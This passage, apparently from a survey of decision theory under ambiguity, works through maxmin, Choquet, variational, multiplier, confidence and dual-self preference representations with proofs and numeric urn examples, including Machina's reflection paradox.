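With finitely many states and unbounded utilities, we can prove it with the separating prior from the dual formula. For any profile φ, quasiconcavity gives a prior p* under which every profile strictly better than φ has a higher expected utility than φ. Take any other profile ψ and add I(φ) − I(ψ) + ε to it, with ε > 0. By constant additivity the result is worth I(φ) + ε, so it is better than φ, and its expected utility under p* is higher. Letting ε shrink to 0 gives

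∫ψ dp* − I(ψ) ≥ ∫φ dp* − I(φ) for every ψ.

By homogeneity, if the left side were negative for some ψ, multiplying ψ by a large enough number would push it below the fixed number on the right. So ∫ψ dp* ≥ I(ψ) for every ψ. Setting ψ = 0 gives ∫φ dp* ≤ I(φ), and therefore ∫φ dp* = I(φ). Let C contain every prior p with ∫ψ dp ≥ I(ψ) for all ψ. No prior in C gives φ an expected utility below I(φ), and p*, which is in C, gives exactly I(φ), so I(φ) is the minimum expected utility of φ over C.

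Choices also determine C uniquely. As Gilboa and Schmeidler show, if two closed convex sets differ, a hyperplane separates some prior in one of them from the other set. This hyperplane corresponds to an act whose minimum expected utility differs between the two sets. A constant act with a utility between the two minimums is then better than that act under one set and worse under the other.

### Choquet expected utility

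Schmeidler's own rule starts from a capacity v instead of a set of priors. For a profile with no negative entries, the value is the Choquet integral

I(φ) = ∫₀^∞ v(φ ≥ t) dt,

where v(φ ≥ t) is the weight of the event that φ yields at least t. We can picture the profile as a stack of thin horizontal layers, each of which counts in proportion to the weight of the states that reach it.

Take the unknown urn with v(red) = 0.4 and v(black) = 0.3. The profile (1, 3) yields 1 for sure and another 2 if the ball is black, so it is worth 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. Similarly, (3, 1) is worth 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Their sum, (4, 4), is worth 4, which is more than 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4, as superadditivity requires. If we raise the weights to 0.6 for red and 0.5 for black, (1, 3) is worth 2 and (3, 1) is worth 2.2. These values add up to 4.2, but (4, 4) is still worth 4, so superadditivity fails. With two states, v is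 convex exactly when the weights of the two colours add up to at most 1.

The Choquet rule is superadditive exactly when v is convex. To see that convexity is necessary, take one bet that yields 1 on an event A and another that yields 1 on an event B. Their sum yields 2 on A ∩ B and 1 on the rest of A ∪ B, so it is worth v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B). The separate bets are worth v(A) + v(B) in total, so superadditivity requires v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B), which is the convexity inequality.

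Sufficiency follows from Schmeidler's 1986 result. When v is convex, the Choquet value is the minimum expected utility over the core of v, the set of priors that assign every event at least as much weight as v does. In the first example above, the core contains the priors with a probability of red between 0.4 and 0.7. The minimum expected utility of (1, 3) is 1.6, reached at 0.7, and the minimum for (3, 1) is 1.8, reached at 0.4.

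To prove this for finitely many states, we list the states from best to worst under φ and let p give each state the amount by which v rises when we add it to the ones before it. Then p and v agree on every event of the form φ ≥ t, so the expected utility of φ under p equals its Choquet value. Convexity means that adding a state to a larger event raises v by at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. If we build any event E by adding its states in the same order, each step therefore raises v by at most the probability that p gives the new state. So v(E) ≤ p(E), and p is in the core. Any other prior in the core gives each event φ ≥ t at least the weight that v does, so its expected utility cannot be lower. The Choquet value is therefore the minimum expected utility over the core, and it is superadditive because a minimum of linear functions is superadditive.

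Comonotonic independence is the axiom that characterises the Choquet rule. Two acts are comonotonic if there is no pair of states where one act gives a better outcome in the first state than in the second and the other act does the reverse. Such acts do not hedge each other, and Schmeidler required independence only for them. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so a Choquet agent satisfies certainty independence.

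Every maxmin rule on two states is also a Choquet rule, but with more states some maxmin rules are not. In the four-colour urn, a Choquet agent who gives each event its guaranteed probability values the even mixture of the bets on "red or blue" and "green or blue" at 1. A maxmin agent whose priors are all the compositions consistent with the same facts values the mixture at 2, because the mixture's expected utility is 2 under every composition. The guaranteed probabilities of separate events leave out a fact that the set of priors includes, that the urn always has as many white balls as blue ones.

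### Certainty independence without a taste for hedging

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, dropped Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom and kept Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms. Theorists call the resulting preferences invariant biseparable. The functional I is positively homogeneous and constant additive, but may be neither quasiconcave nor quasiconvex. The class includes the maxmin rule and every Choquet rule, whether or not the capacity v is convex.

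A set of priors still exists for these agents. An act f is unambiguously better than g if the agent prefers f to g and still does however we mix both with a third act. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that f is unambiguously better than g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior in some set C. They then write the value of an act as a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities over C. The weight on the lowest is the agent's coefficient of ambiguity aversion for that act, and it must be the same for any two acts whose expected utilities put the priors in C in the same order.

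For a maxmin agent, C is the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem and the coefficient is always 1. Among agents with the same C, the maxmin agent is therefore the most ambiguity averse. The agent need not be extremely cautious in absolute terms, since C may be small.

Choices alone may not determine the set of priors and the coefficient separately. Suppose an agent has the priors from 0.3 to 0.7 and puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case. This agent values the bet on black at 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 1.6. A maxmin agent with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 also values it at 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and with two states the two agents make the same choices. Ghirardato and colleagues' definition assigns both agents the narrower set and a coefficient of 1. Justifying the wider set would require evidence other than these choices, such as what the agent has been told about the urn.

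### Keeping only the shifts: variational preferences

Certainty independence lets us change both the constant act and its weight in a mixture. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, kept only the first freedom. Their axiom of weak certainty independence holds the weight fixed:

if αf + (1 − α)x ≽ αg + (1 − α)x, then αf + (1 − α)y ≽ αg + (1 − α)y.

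Grant and Polak's axiom of constant absolute ambiguity aversion is the special case in which g is a constant act. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that, when the basic axioms hold and utilities are unbounded above and below, the two axioms are equivalent, and each holds exactly when I is constant additive.

With Schmeidler's axiom added, the rule is

I(φ) = min over p of {∫φ dp + c(p)},

where c(p) is a cost between 0 and infinity. Most of the proof is already above. The inequality

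∫ψ dp* − I(ψ) ≥ ∫φ dp* − I(φ)

used quasiconcavity and constant additivity, but not homogeneity. Define c(p) as the highest value of I(ψ) − ∫ψ dp over all profiles ψ. By this definition, ∫φ dp + c(p) is at least I(φ) for every prior. The inequality shows that at p* the highest value occurs at ψ = φ, so ∫φ dp* + c(p*) = I(φ). The cost is never negative, because ψ = 0 gives 0, and it is convex, because it is a supremum of functions that are linear in p.

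One common reading of the formula is a game in which Nature chooses a prior p to make the agent as badly off as possible, but must add c(p) to the agent's expected utility. The maxmin rule is the case in which c is zero for priors in C and infinite for all others. With intermediate values of c, an agent can take a pessimistic prior seriously when the stakes are high and ignore it when they are low.

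The best-known example is the multiplier rule that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into macroeconomics. The agent has a reference model q but worries that it may be wrong. The cost of another prior is c(p) = θR(p‖q), where θ > 0 and

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, a measure of how far p departs from q. A high θ makes departures expensive, so the agent behaves almost like an expected utility maximiser with prior q.

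The minimising prior gives each state a probability proportional to q(s) exp(−φ(s)/θ), which shifts probability toward the bad states. Substituting it into the formula gives

I(φ) = −θ log E_q[exp(−φ/θ)].

With θ = 1, this is the exponential rule from the earlier sections. For the bet (0, 4) with equal reference weights, the minimising prior gives the losing state a probability of 0.982. Under this prior, the bet's expected utility is 0.072 and the entropy cost is 0.603. Their sum is 0.675, the value found earlier.

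The multiplier rule is thus both variational and a case of second-order expected utility. Second-order expected utility satisfies the sure-thing principle because it adds up a separate term for each state. Most variational rules violate the sure-thing principle, and Strzalecki uses the principle to distinguish multiplier preferences from other variational preferences.

Mean-variance preferences, the standard criterion in portfolio theory, also belong to the variational class, as Chateauneuf and Faro note, but only over the range where they are monotone. Take equal reference weights and the cost c(p) = 2(2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the first state. For the bet (0, 4), the minimising prior is p = 0.75 and the value is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This equals the mean, 2, minus one eighth of the variance, 4. The two formulas agree up to (0, 8), which has a value of 2. The mean-variance formula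 then gives (0, 12) a value of only 1.5, ranking it below (0, 8) despite its larger prize. Because p cannot exceed 1, the variational formula instead gives (0, 12), and every larger bet of this kind, a value of 2.

Any agent in this class has such a ceiling if they attach a finite cost to the prior under which the bet certainly loses, because the bet's value can never exceed that cost. For the multiplier agent with θ = 1, the ceiling is log 2, or about 0.693, so this agent would choose a sure utility of 0.7 over the bet no matter how large the prize.

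Scaling does not appear in Maccheroni and colleagues' axiom, but every variational rule is concave and therefore positively subhomogeneous. The penalty c also explains this. Shrinking the profile by γ leaves c unchanged, so the penalty for departing from the reference model is larger relative to what is at stake, and the agent moves less far toward pessimistic priors. Fabbri and colleagues point out that when a worst outcome exists and has utility 0, variational agents therefore have increasing relative ambiguity aversion, or constant relative ambiguity aversion in the maxmin case.

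### Keeping only the scaling: confidence preferences

The other half of certainty independence is worst independence, which makes I positively homogeneous and, with utilities from 0 upward, gives G(t, p) = t × G(1, p). If we write d(p) for 1/G(1, p), the dual formula becomes

I(φ) = inf over p of (∫φ dp)/d(p).

Chateauneuf and Faro call d(p) the agent's confidence in the prior p. It lies between 0 and 1, because G(t, p) is never below t. When d(p) = 1, the expected utility under p is unchanged. Dividing by a lower confidence raises that expected utility, so p is less likely to determine the act's value.

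Chateauneuf and Faro's example for the unknown urn is d(p) = 4p(1 − p), which gives full confidence to equal proportions and none to an urn of a single colour. The square-root rule has the same d. Chateauneuf and Faro also let the agent discard every prior whose confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.84, the priors from 0.3 to 0.7 remain. The bet on black has expected utility 4(1 − p). Dividing this by d(p) gives 1/p, which is lowest on this range at 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A maxmin agent with the same range values the bet at 1.2, because the agent treats the prior 0.7 as no less credible than the prior ½.

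Confidence preferences handle the three-colour urn in a similar way. The probability of red is fixed at 1/3, and a prior that gives black probability b has confidence 9b(2/3 − b). With the same threshold, the bet on red is worth 1.33 and the bet on black 0.95, while "black or yellow" is worth 2.67 and "red or yellow" 2.49. Confidence preferences therefore give both of the usual preferences with the colours themselves as states, which no second-order rule does.

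The threshold requires another axiom, bounded attraction for certainty, which limits how much an agent can gain when a sure amount improves an ambiguous act. In terms of I, there is a number λ ≥ 1 such that

I(φ + k) ≤ I(φ) + λk for every k ≥ 0,

and the threshold can be set at 1/λ. If λ = 1, the agent is back to the maxmin rule. The unrestricted square-root rule violates the axiom for every λ. Starting from (0, 4), a tiny sure gain of k raises its value by roughly √k, which is many times k when k is small.

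Confidence rules impose no condition on sure gains beyond that ceiling, but the floor follows from quasiconcavity and homogeneity. Together these properties make I superadditive, so I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + I(k) = I(φ) + k. The same bound follows from the formula, because adding k to the profile adds k/d(p) ≥ k to the amount under each prior. Every confidence rule is therefore constant superadditive, and agents who use one have decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, or constant aversion in the maxmin case.

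The table applies five rules to the bet (0, 4), the same bet plus a sure gain of 1, and the same bet at half scale. All five rules treat the two colours alike.

| Rule | (0, 4) | (1, 5) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, priors 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Multiplier, θ = 1 | 0.675 | 1.675 | 0.566 |
| Variational, c(p) = 2(2p − 1)² | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| Confidence, d(p) = 4p(1 − p), threshold 0.84 | 1.429 | 2.618 | 0.714 |
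| Second-order, h(t) = t + √t | 1.697 | 2.912 | 0.808 |

Only the last rule has strictly decreasing relative ambiguity aversion, which no concave rule can have. Baillon and Placido's experiment found decreasing absolute and relative ambiguity aversion in the aggregate. If an individual who likes to hedge also shows this pattern, neither the variational nor the confidence family describes that person.

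### The rules side by side

In the next table, "increasing" and "decreasing" include "constant", and every rule also satisfies the four basic axioms.

| Rule | Further axioms | Properties of I | G(t, p) | Absolute aversion | Relative aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Full independence | Linear | t at p = q, infinite elsewhere | Constant | Constant |
| Maxmin | Schmeidler's axiom, certainty independence | Superadditive, homogeneous, constant additive | t on C, infinite elsewhere | Constant | Constant |
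| Choquet, convex v | Schmeidler's axiom, comonotonic independence | As for maxmin, and additive for comonotonic profiles | t on the core of v, infinite elsewhere | Constant | Constant |
| Invariant biseparable | Certainty independence | Homogeneous, constant additive | Does not recover I in general | Constant | Constant |
| Variational | Schmeidler's axiom, weak certainty independence | Concave, constant additive | t + c(p) | Constant | Increasing |
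| Multiplier | As for variational, and the sure-thing principle | Concave, constant additive | t + θR(p‖q) | Constant | Increasing |
| Confidence | Schmeidler's axiom, worst independence | Superadditive, homogeneous | t/d(p) | Decreasing | Constant |

The entries for G assume that utilities start at 0 for the confidence rule and are unbounded in both directions for the others. This affects how we interpret the priors. When utilities start at 0, the maxmin agent with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 has a finite G even outside that range. At p = 0.85, the agent's best profile with expected utility t is (0, t/0.15), which the agent values at 2t. So the agent also has a confidence representation with d(0.85) = ½, even though adding this prior doesn't lower the value of any act. Chateauneuf and Faro work out a similar example and conclude that Gilboa and Schmeidler's set consists only of the priors with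 d(p) = 1.

The variational and confidence families overlap only in the maxmin rule. On a utility scale that starts at 0, a rule in both families has a quasiconcave I that is constant additive and homogeneous, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that these properties characterize maxmin. An applied economist who wants ambiguity aversion to vary with the stakes must therefore choose whether it varies with sure gains (confidence) or with scale (variational), or use a rule outside both families.

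Economists use several of these rules to value consumption over time. In recursive utility, the value of a consumption plan today depends on current consumption and on the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value, so value appears on both sides of the equation that defines it. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, give conditions on consumption growth under which this equation has a solution whenever the certainty equivalent is monotone and subhomogeneous. Their proof that the solution is unique also uses concavity, but only for pairs of profiles in which one is at least as good as the other everywhere. The concave rules in the table have the properties that these results require of the certainty equivalent.

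Homogeneity also simplifies the problem in economies where growth depends on a current state, such as a boom or a slump. The economist can look for a solution equal to current consumption times a function of the state, instead of solving for the value of every possible history. With a standard calibration in which consumers cannot observe the growth regime, Montrucchio and Stanca find a unique solution under multiple priors, the smooth ambiguity model and Hansen and Sargent's rule. In a version with a shorter-lived slump, raising growth in both regimes by about 8.3% is enough to rule out any solution under smooth ambiguity, but their condition for ruling one out under multiple priors requires an increase of about 15.5%.

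### Acts that move in opposite directions

Comonotonic independence keeps the independence axiom only where mixing offers no hedge. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2025), in *Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms*, studied the opposite restriction, to anticomonotonic acts, where mixing offers as much hedging as possible. Two acts are anticomonotonic if there are no two states such that both acts are better in the first than in the second. The bets on red and on black from Ellsberg's urn are an example.

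Independence for anticomonotonic acts implies full expected utility, although Principi and colleagues at first expected it to give another foundation for the Choquet rule. The core of their proof has three steps and concerns a functional I that satisfies I(φ + ψ) = I(φ) + I(ψ) for every anticomonotonic pair φ and ψ.

1. φ and −φ are anticomonotonic and add up to 0, so I(−φ) = −I(φ).
2. If φ and ψ are comonotonic, then φ + ψ and −ψ are anticomonotonic. So I(φ) = I(φ + ψ) − I(ψ), and I is additive for comonotonic pairs as well.
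3. Number the states in any order. Every profile is the sum of one part that rises along the list and one that falls. To add two profiles, we combine their rising parts, combine their falling parts, and then add the two results. Each of these additions involves a comonotonic or an anticomonotonic pair, so I is additive for all profiles.

With monotonicity, additivity makes I linear, so the restriction adds no decision rule to the table. It does narrow the debate over expected utility, because defenders of independence need to defend it only for acts that move in opposite directions, and experimenters who want to refute it can concentrate on those acts. Ellsberg's two-colour bets are such acts. Additivity would require the values of (4, 0) and (0, 4) to sum to 4, but for the maxmin agent with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 they sum to 2.4.

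The restriction does not change certainty independence or its two halves. A constant act is both comonotonic and anticomonotonic with every act, so the restricted axioms cover the same mixtures as the originals.

Schmeidler's axiom is different, because it compares two acts that may both be uncertain. If the agent maximises expected utility but utility may be curved, as with money prizes, the axiom restricted to anticomonotonic acts is still equivalent to concave utility. But Principi and colleagues show that under the Choquet rule the restricted axiom is weaker than the original. They extend a result of Aouani, Chateauneuf and Ventura to prove that it holds exactly when v is pseudo-convex, which means that the convexity inequality must hold for any two events that are disjoint or jointly cover all the states, but may fail for other pairs.

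The four-colour urn gives such a case. The Choquet agent gives weight ½ to "red or blue", "green or blue", "red or white", "green or white" and every event with three colours, and 0 to every other event short of the whole urn. The inequality holds for all disjoint pairs and all pairs that cover the urn. It fails for "red or blue" and "green or blue", whose weights add up to 1, while "red, green or blue" has weight ½ and "blue" has weight 0. Bets on these two events move in opposite directions between red and green but in the same direction between blue and white, so the restricted axiom does not apply to them. The agent therefore likes to hedge whenever two acts are exact opposites in this sense, but is worse off mixing these two bets.

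Principi and colleagues also construct a family of "double-cautious" rules that can differ from the maxmin rule in the same way. Under these rules, the agent gives a weight above ½ only to the whole state space, and if an event has positive weight, its complement has zero weight. These rules always satisfy the restricted axiom but may violate the full one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem therefore needs Schmeidler's axiom to hold for acts that are only partly opposed. Ellsberg's urns cannot provide evidence for this, because a pseudo-convex v is always convex when there are two or three states. An experiment needs at least four states to distinguish the two versions of the axiom for a Choquet agent.

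## Functionals without a preference for mixing

Ellsberg's bets have only two prizes. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* (Machina, 2009) describes bets with more prizes that pose the same kind of problem for Choquet expected utility as Ellsberg's bets posed for expected utility. They also pose a problem for most rules that satisfy Schmeidler's axiom. Some theorists have responded by dropping the axiom, and with it the quasiconcavity of I.

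### Machina's reflection example

An urn contains balls marked 1, 2, 3 and 4. Half of the balls are marked 1 or 2 and the other half 3 or 4, but the proportions within each half are unknown. We give the three prizes the utilities 0, 2 and 4.

| Bet | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Reading the row for A backwards gives D, and reading the row for B backwards gives C. The agent knows exactly as much about balls 1 and 2 as about balls 4 and 3, so A should be as good as D, and B as good as C. An agent who prefers B to A should therefore prefer C to D.

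A Choquet agent can't do this. With capacity v, A is worth 2v(1, 2 or 3) + 2v(2), and B is worth 2v(1, 2 or 3) + 2v(3), so the agent prefers B to A exactly when v(3) > v(2). C is worth 2v(2, 3 or 4) + 2v(2), and D is worth 2v(2, 3 or 4) + 2v(3), so the same agent prefers D to C. Because the urn is symmetric, the agent must then be indifferent among all four bets. This result follows from a property called tail-separability. In *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, L'Haridon and Placido (2010) offered people these choices, and over 70% of them violated tail-separability.

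An agent has reasons to care about the difference between A and B. B leaves no ambiguity in the first half of the urn, but in the second half the agent may get either the best prize or the worst. A has some ambiguity in both halves, but less than B has in the second. Dillenberger (2015) explains that with three prizes, someone may prefer ambiguity between the top two to ambiguity between the bottom two, a preference that bets with only two prizes can't reveal. Joffily and van de Laar (2025), in *A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox*, attribute the ambiguity aversion in both Ellsberg's and Machina's examples to pessimistic beliefs about unobserved outcomes. They predict stronger aversion when the middle prize is closer to the worst one.

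*Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) showed that Machina's examples also falsify maxmin, variational preferences, the smooth model and α-maxmin. An α-maxmin agent gives a fixed weight α to an act's lowest expected utility over a set of priors, and 1 − α to its highest.

In the reflection example, mixing B and C half and half gives (1, 3, 3, 1). A gives 1 more than this mixture on balls 1 and 2 and 1 less on balls 3 and 4. Each pair makes up half of the urn, so A and the mixture have the same expected utility whatever the composition. Maxmin, variational and smooth agents who consider only possible compositions are therefore indifferent between A and the mixture. B and C are also equally good, so by Schmeidler's axiom the mixture is at least as good as B, and hence so is A. An agent who satisfies the axiom may therefore prefer A to B but can never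 prefer B to A. The same argument works if the middle prize has utility m instead of 2, with weight m/4 on B.

The α-maxmin rule need not satisfy Schmeidler's axiom, but if α is above ½ and the agent treats the two marks within each half alike, A is still at least as good as B. If α is below ½, the agent can prefer B, but would also seek ambiguity in Ellsberg's two-colour urn.

### Optimism and Pessimism

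Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, replace the maxmin agent's single set of priors with a collection 𝒫 of sets. The agent's value for a profile is

I(φ) = max over P in 𝒫 of min over p in P of ∫φ dp.

They describe this as a game between two selves. Optimism first picks a set of priors P from 𝒫 to maximize the value, and Pessimism then picks a prior from P to minimize it. If 𝒫 contains only one set, this is the maxmin rule. If every set in 𝒫 contains only one prior, Pessimism has no choice, and the value is the highest expected utility across those priors.

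An agent who follows a rule of this kind can prefer B to A. Suppose Optimism picks one half of Machina's urn and treats its two marks as equally common, while Pessimism picks the proportions in the other half, where each mark's share must be between 20% and 80%. For B, Optimism leaves Pessimism the first half, where every ball pays 2, so B is worth 2. A has ambiguity in both halves, and Optimism can remove it from only one, so A is worth 1.7. By symmetry, C is worth 2 and D is worth 1.7. The mixture of B and C, (1, 3, 3, 1), is worth only 1.7, so this agent loses by mixing them.

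The agent still counts as ambiguity averse by Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition. Both of Optimism's sets contain the prior that gives each mark probability ¼, so no act is worth more than its expected utility under that prior. Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that a dual-self rule satisfies Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition exactly when some prior belongs to every set in 𝒫.

They also define weaker degrees of ambiguity aversion. An agent is k-ambiguity averse if any mixture of k equally good acts that removes all the ambiguity is at least as good as each of the acts. This holds exactly when any k sets in 𝒫 have a prior in common. The condition is sufficient because the sets Optimism would choose for the k acts then share a prior. Under that prior, each act's expected utility is at least as high as its value, and the average of these expected utilities is the utility of the mixture.

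This helps with the ten-colour urn, where many people would rather bet on one colour from the unknown urn than from the known one. Let 𝒫 contain one set for each colour, made up of all priors that give that colour a probability of at least 0.15. If a win has utility 4, a bet on one colour is worth 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the same bet on the known urn. A bet on any five colours is also worth only 0.6, compared with 2 for the known urn. The agent therefore seeks ambiguity when winning is unlikely and avoids it when the chances are about even. Any six of the sets share a prior, but no seven do, because 7 × 0.15 is more than 1.

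Another pattern depends on familiarity. Some people seem to seek ambiguity in domestic stocks and avoid it in foreign ones. No α-maxmin agent can do both. For a bet that pays 4 if an event occurs and a bet that pays 4 if it does not, the two values add up to

4 + 4(1 − 2α)(p_max − p_min),

where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest probabilities of the event. Under expected utility the sum is 4. Here it is below 4 for every ambiguous event if α > ½, and above 4 for every ambiguous event if α < ½. Chandrasekher and colleagues avoid this by using a different set for each term. Suppose the pessimistic term fixes the probability of a rise in domestic stocks at ½ and leaves foreign stocks open, while the optimistic term does the reverse. With α = ½, a bet on domestic stocks rising is worth 3 and one on foreign stocks rising is worth 1, and the same is true of bets on them falling. A fair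 coin is worth 2.

The dual-self rules are exactly the invariant biseparable preferences, which satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. To see why such preferences have the dual-self form, take finitely many states and let utilities be any real numbers. For each profile ψ, let P_ψ contain every prior under which ψ has an expected utility of at least I(ψ). By definition, the lowest expected utility of φ over P_φ is at least I(φ). By linear programming duality, the lowest expected utility of φ over any P_ψ is the highest value of aI(ψ) + b for which a ≥ 0 and aψ + b ≤ φ. For any such a and b, monotonicity and certainty independence give I(φ) ≥ I(aψ + b) = aI(ψ) + b, so this lowest expected utility is at most I(φ). So the maximum of φ's lowest expected utility over all the sets P_ψ is I(φ).

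Each P_ψ is a half-space, the set of all priors on one side of a hyperplane. Many other collections give the same choices, but Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that they all become the same collection once we replace each set with the half-spaces that contain it and add any limits of these half-spaces. After this replacement, one agent is more ambiguity averse than another with the same u exactly when the first agent's Optimism has fewer sets to choose from.

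The dual form also gives a way to update on new information. Suppose that after learning that event E occurred, the agent finds an act f at least as good as a constant act x exactly when, beforehand, the agent found "f if E occurs, x otherwise" at least as good as x. Chandrasekher and colleagues show that the agent must then update every prior in every set by Bayes' rule. The usual method for an α-maxmin agent, which updates the set of priors and leaves α unchanged, can produce different updated preferences from two descriptions of the same initial preferences.

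### Every functional as a maximum

If we drop certainty independence as well, only the four basic axioms remain. The game between the selves still exists, but with a more general set of moves. Every normalised, monotone and continuous I is a maximum of quasiconcave functions, and we can write

I(φ) = max over G in 𝒢 of inf over p of G(∫φ dp, p),

where every G in the collection 𝒢 is quasiconvex and increasing in its first argument. Optimism now picks a function G, and Pessimism picks a prior. Chandrasekher and colleagues proved this for finitely many states, and Fabbri and colleagues extended it to any number.

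The proof is short if there are finitely many states and utilities have no limits. For each profile ψ, define

H_ψ(φ) = I(ψ + min(φ − ψ)),

where min(φ − ψ) is the smallest entry of φ − ψ. We raise or lower ψ by the same amount in every state until it just fits under φ, and then take its value. For example, if ψ = (0, 4) and φ = (1, 6), we raise ψ by 1, so H_ψ(φ) = I(1, 5). Monotonicity means that H_ψ(φ) is never above I(φ), and the two are equal when ψ = φ. So I(φ) is the maximum of H_ψ(φ) over all ψ. Each H_ψ is quasiconcave because it is an increasing function of min(φ − ψ), which is concave in φ.

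The smallest entry of φ − ψ is also its lowest expected utility over all priors, since Pessimism can put all the probability on the state with the smallest difference. This gives an explicit formula for G:

G_ψ(t, p) = I(ψ + t − ∫ψ dp).

It rises with t, and it is quasiconvex because it is an increasing function of something linear in t and p.

This form does not restrict choices beyond the four axioms. It is useful because we can impose further properties on the functions G without also imposing a preference for hedging.

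### Decreasing ambiguity aversion without quasiconcavity

In Fabbri and colleagues' Theorem 1, an agent who satisfies the basic axioms has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion exactly when we can choose a collection 𝒢 in which every G is constant superadditive in its first argument:

G(t + k, p) ≥ G(t, p) + k for every k ≥ 0.

Their Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for decreasing relative ambiguity aversion. In it, the worst outcome has utility 0, and G(γt, p) ≤ γG(t, p) for every γ between 0 and 1.

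With unbounded utilities, the first result follows directly from the formula for G_ψ. Raising t by k adds k to the profile inside I, so if I is constant superadditive, G_ψ is too. In the other direction, if raising t by k raises every G by at least k, then the infimum over priors and the maximum over 𝒢 also rise by at least k. For the second theorem, we scale ψ instead of shifting it, which gives G_ψ(t, p) = I(tψ/∫ψ dp) for priors under which ψ has positive expected utility. Fabbri and colleagues' full proof also covers bounded utilities, by first extending I to higher profiles in a way that preserves the property.

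Some agents who violate constant additivity fall outside Theorem 1. Chandrasekher and colleagues mention urn experiments in which people avoid ambiguity when a bet can only win and seek it when the bet can only lose. If we measure both bets on one utility scale, adding 4 to the losing bet (−4, 0) gives the winning bet (0, 4). An agent who values the losing bet above −2 and the winning bet below 2 gains less than 4 from the addition, which violates constant superadditivity. Representing this agent's preferences requires the general form without Theorem 1's restriction.

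There is a simpler formula for constant superadditive functionals:

I(φ) = max over ψ ≤ φ of {I(ψ) + min(φ − ψ)}.

To prove it, let m = min(φ − ψ), which is at least 0. The profile ψ + m still fits under φ, so

I(φ) ≥ I(ψ + m) ≥ I(ψ) + m.

Setting ψ = φ gives equality. The formula also implies constant superadditivity, because choosing ψ = φ in the formula for I(φ + k) gives I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + k.

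For superhomogeneous functionals, the difference becomes a ratio. Suppose utilities start at 0 and φ is not 0 in every state. Then

I(φ) = max over ψ ≤ φ of {I(ψ) × min(φ/ψ)},

where ψ is also not 0 everywhere, and the minimum covers only the states where ψ is above 0. If r is this smallest ratio, then r ≥ 1 and rψ fits under φ, so I(φ) ≥ I(rψ) ≥ rI(ψ). Equality again holds at ψ = φ.

### Costs and confidence that depend on the act

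Since min(φ − ψ) is the lowest value of ∫φ dp − ∫ψ dp over all priors, we can rewrite the first formula as

I(φ) = max over ψ ≤ φ of min over p of {∫φ dp + c_ψ(p)}, with c_ψ(p) = I(ψ) − ∫ψ dp.

For each ψ, this has the variational form, but Optimism first chooses the cost function from a set that contains one function for each profile ψ ≤ φ. This set grows when the act improves in every state, because more profiles then satisfy the inequality.

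The square-root agent with equal weights values (0, 4) at 1. A sure gain of 1 turns this bet into (1, 5), for which the cost function from ψ = (0, 4) gives a value of only 1 + 1 = 2. Optimism can now also use the cost function from ψ = (1, 5), which gives the actual value, 2.618. If the set of cost functions had stayed the same, the gain would have added exactly 1.

We can rewrite the ratio formula in the same way:

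I(φ) = max over ψ ≤ φ of min over p of (∫φ dp)/d_ψ(p), with d_ψ(p) = ∫ψ dp/I(ψ).

Here ψ ranges over profiles of positive value, and we exclude priors with d_ψ(p) = 0. This is the confidence form, with a set of confidence functions that grows as the act improves. For example, the agent with h(t) = t + √t values (0, 2) at 0.808. If we double the bet, the old confidence function gives 1.616, but a newly available one gives 1.697.

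We shouldn't interpret these costs and confidence levels too literally. In the standard variational rule the cost is never negative, but c_ψ(p) is negative whenever the expected utility of ψ under p exceeds I(ψ). At ψ = φ, the sum ∫φ dp + c_ψ(p) equals I(φ) for every prior, so Pessimism's choice makes no difference. The sets are also not unique, and Fabbri and colleagues note that many other families of costs may represent the same preferences.

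Even the order of moves is arbitrary. A constant superadditive I also satisfies

I(φ) = min over ψ ≥ φ of max over p of {∫φ dp + I(ψ) − ∫ψ dp},

in which a pessimist chooses the cost function and an optimist chooses the prior. The agent's choices between acts are the same under both descriptions, so they can't show which self moves first.

If I is constant additive, the restriction ψ ≤ φ is unnecessary, because I(ψ + m) = I(ψ) + m for negative m too. Optimism then chooses from the same set of cost functions for every act. The result is the dual-self variational rule of Chandrasekher and colleagues, which characterises the agents who satisfy weak certainty independence and the basic axioms, whether or not they have a taste for hedging.

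### An agent who can influence the odds

Fabbri and colleagues' main example starts from second-order expected utility but replaces the single prior with a finite set Q:

I(φ) = max over q in Q of h⁻¹(E_q[h(φ)]).

They also interpret the maximum in another way, based on work by Jacques Drèze. The agent can take actions that affect which state occurs, and each action leads to a different prior q.

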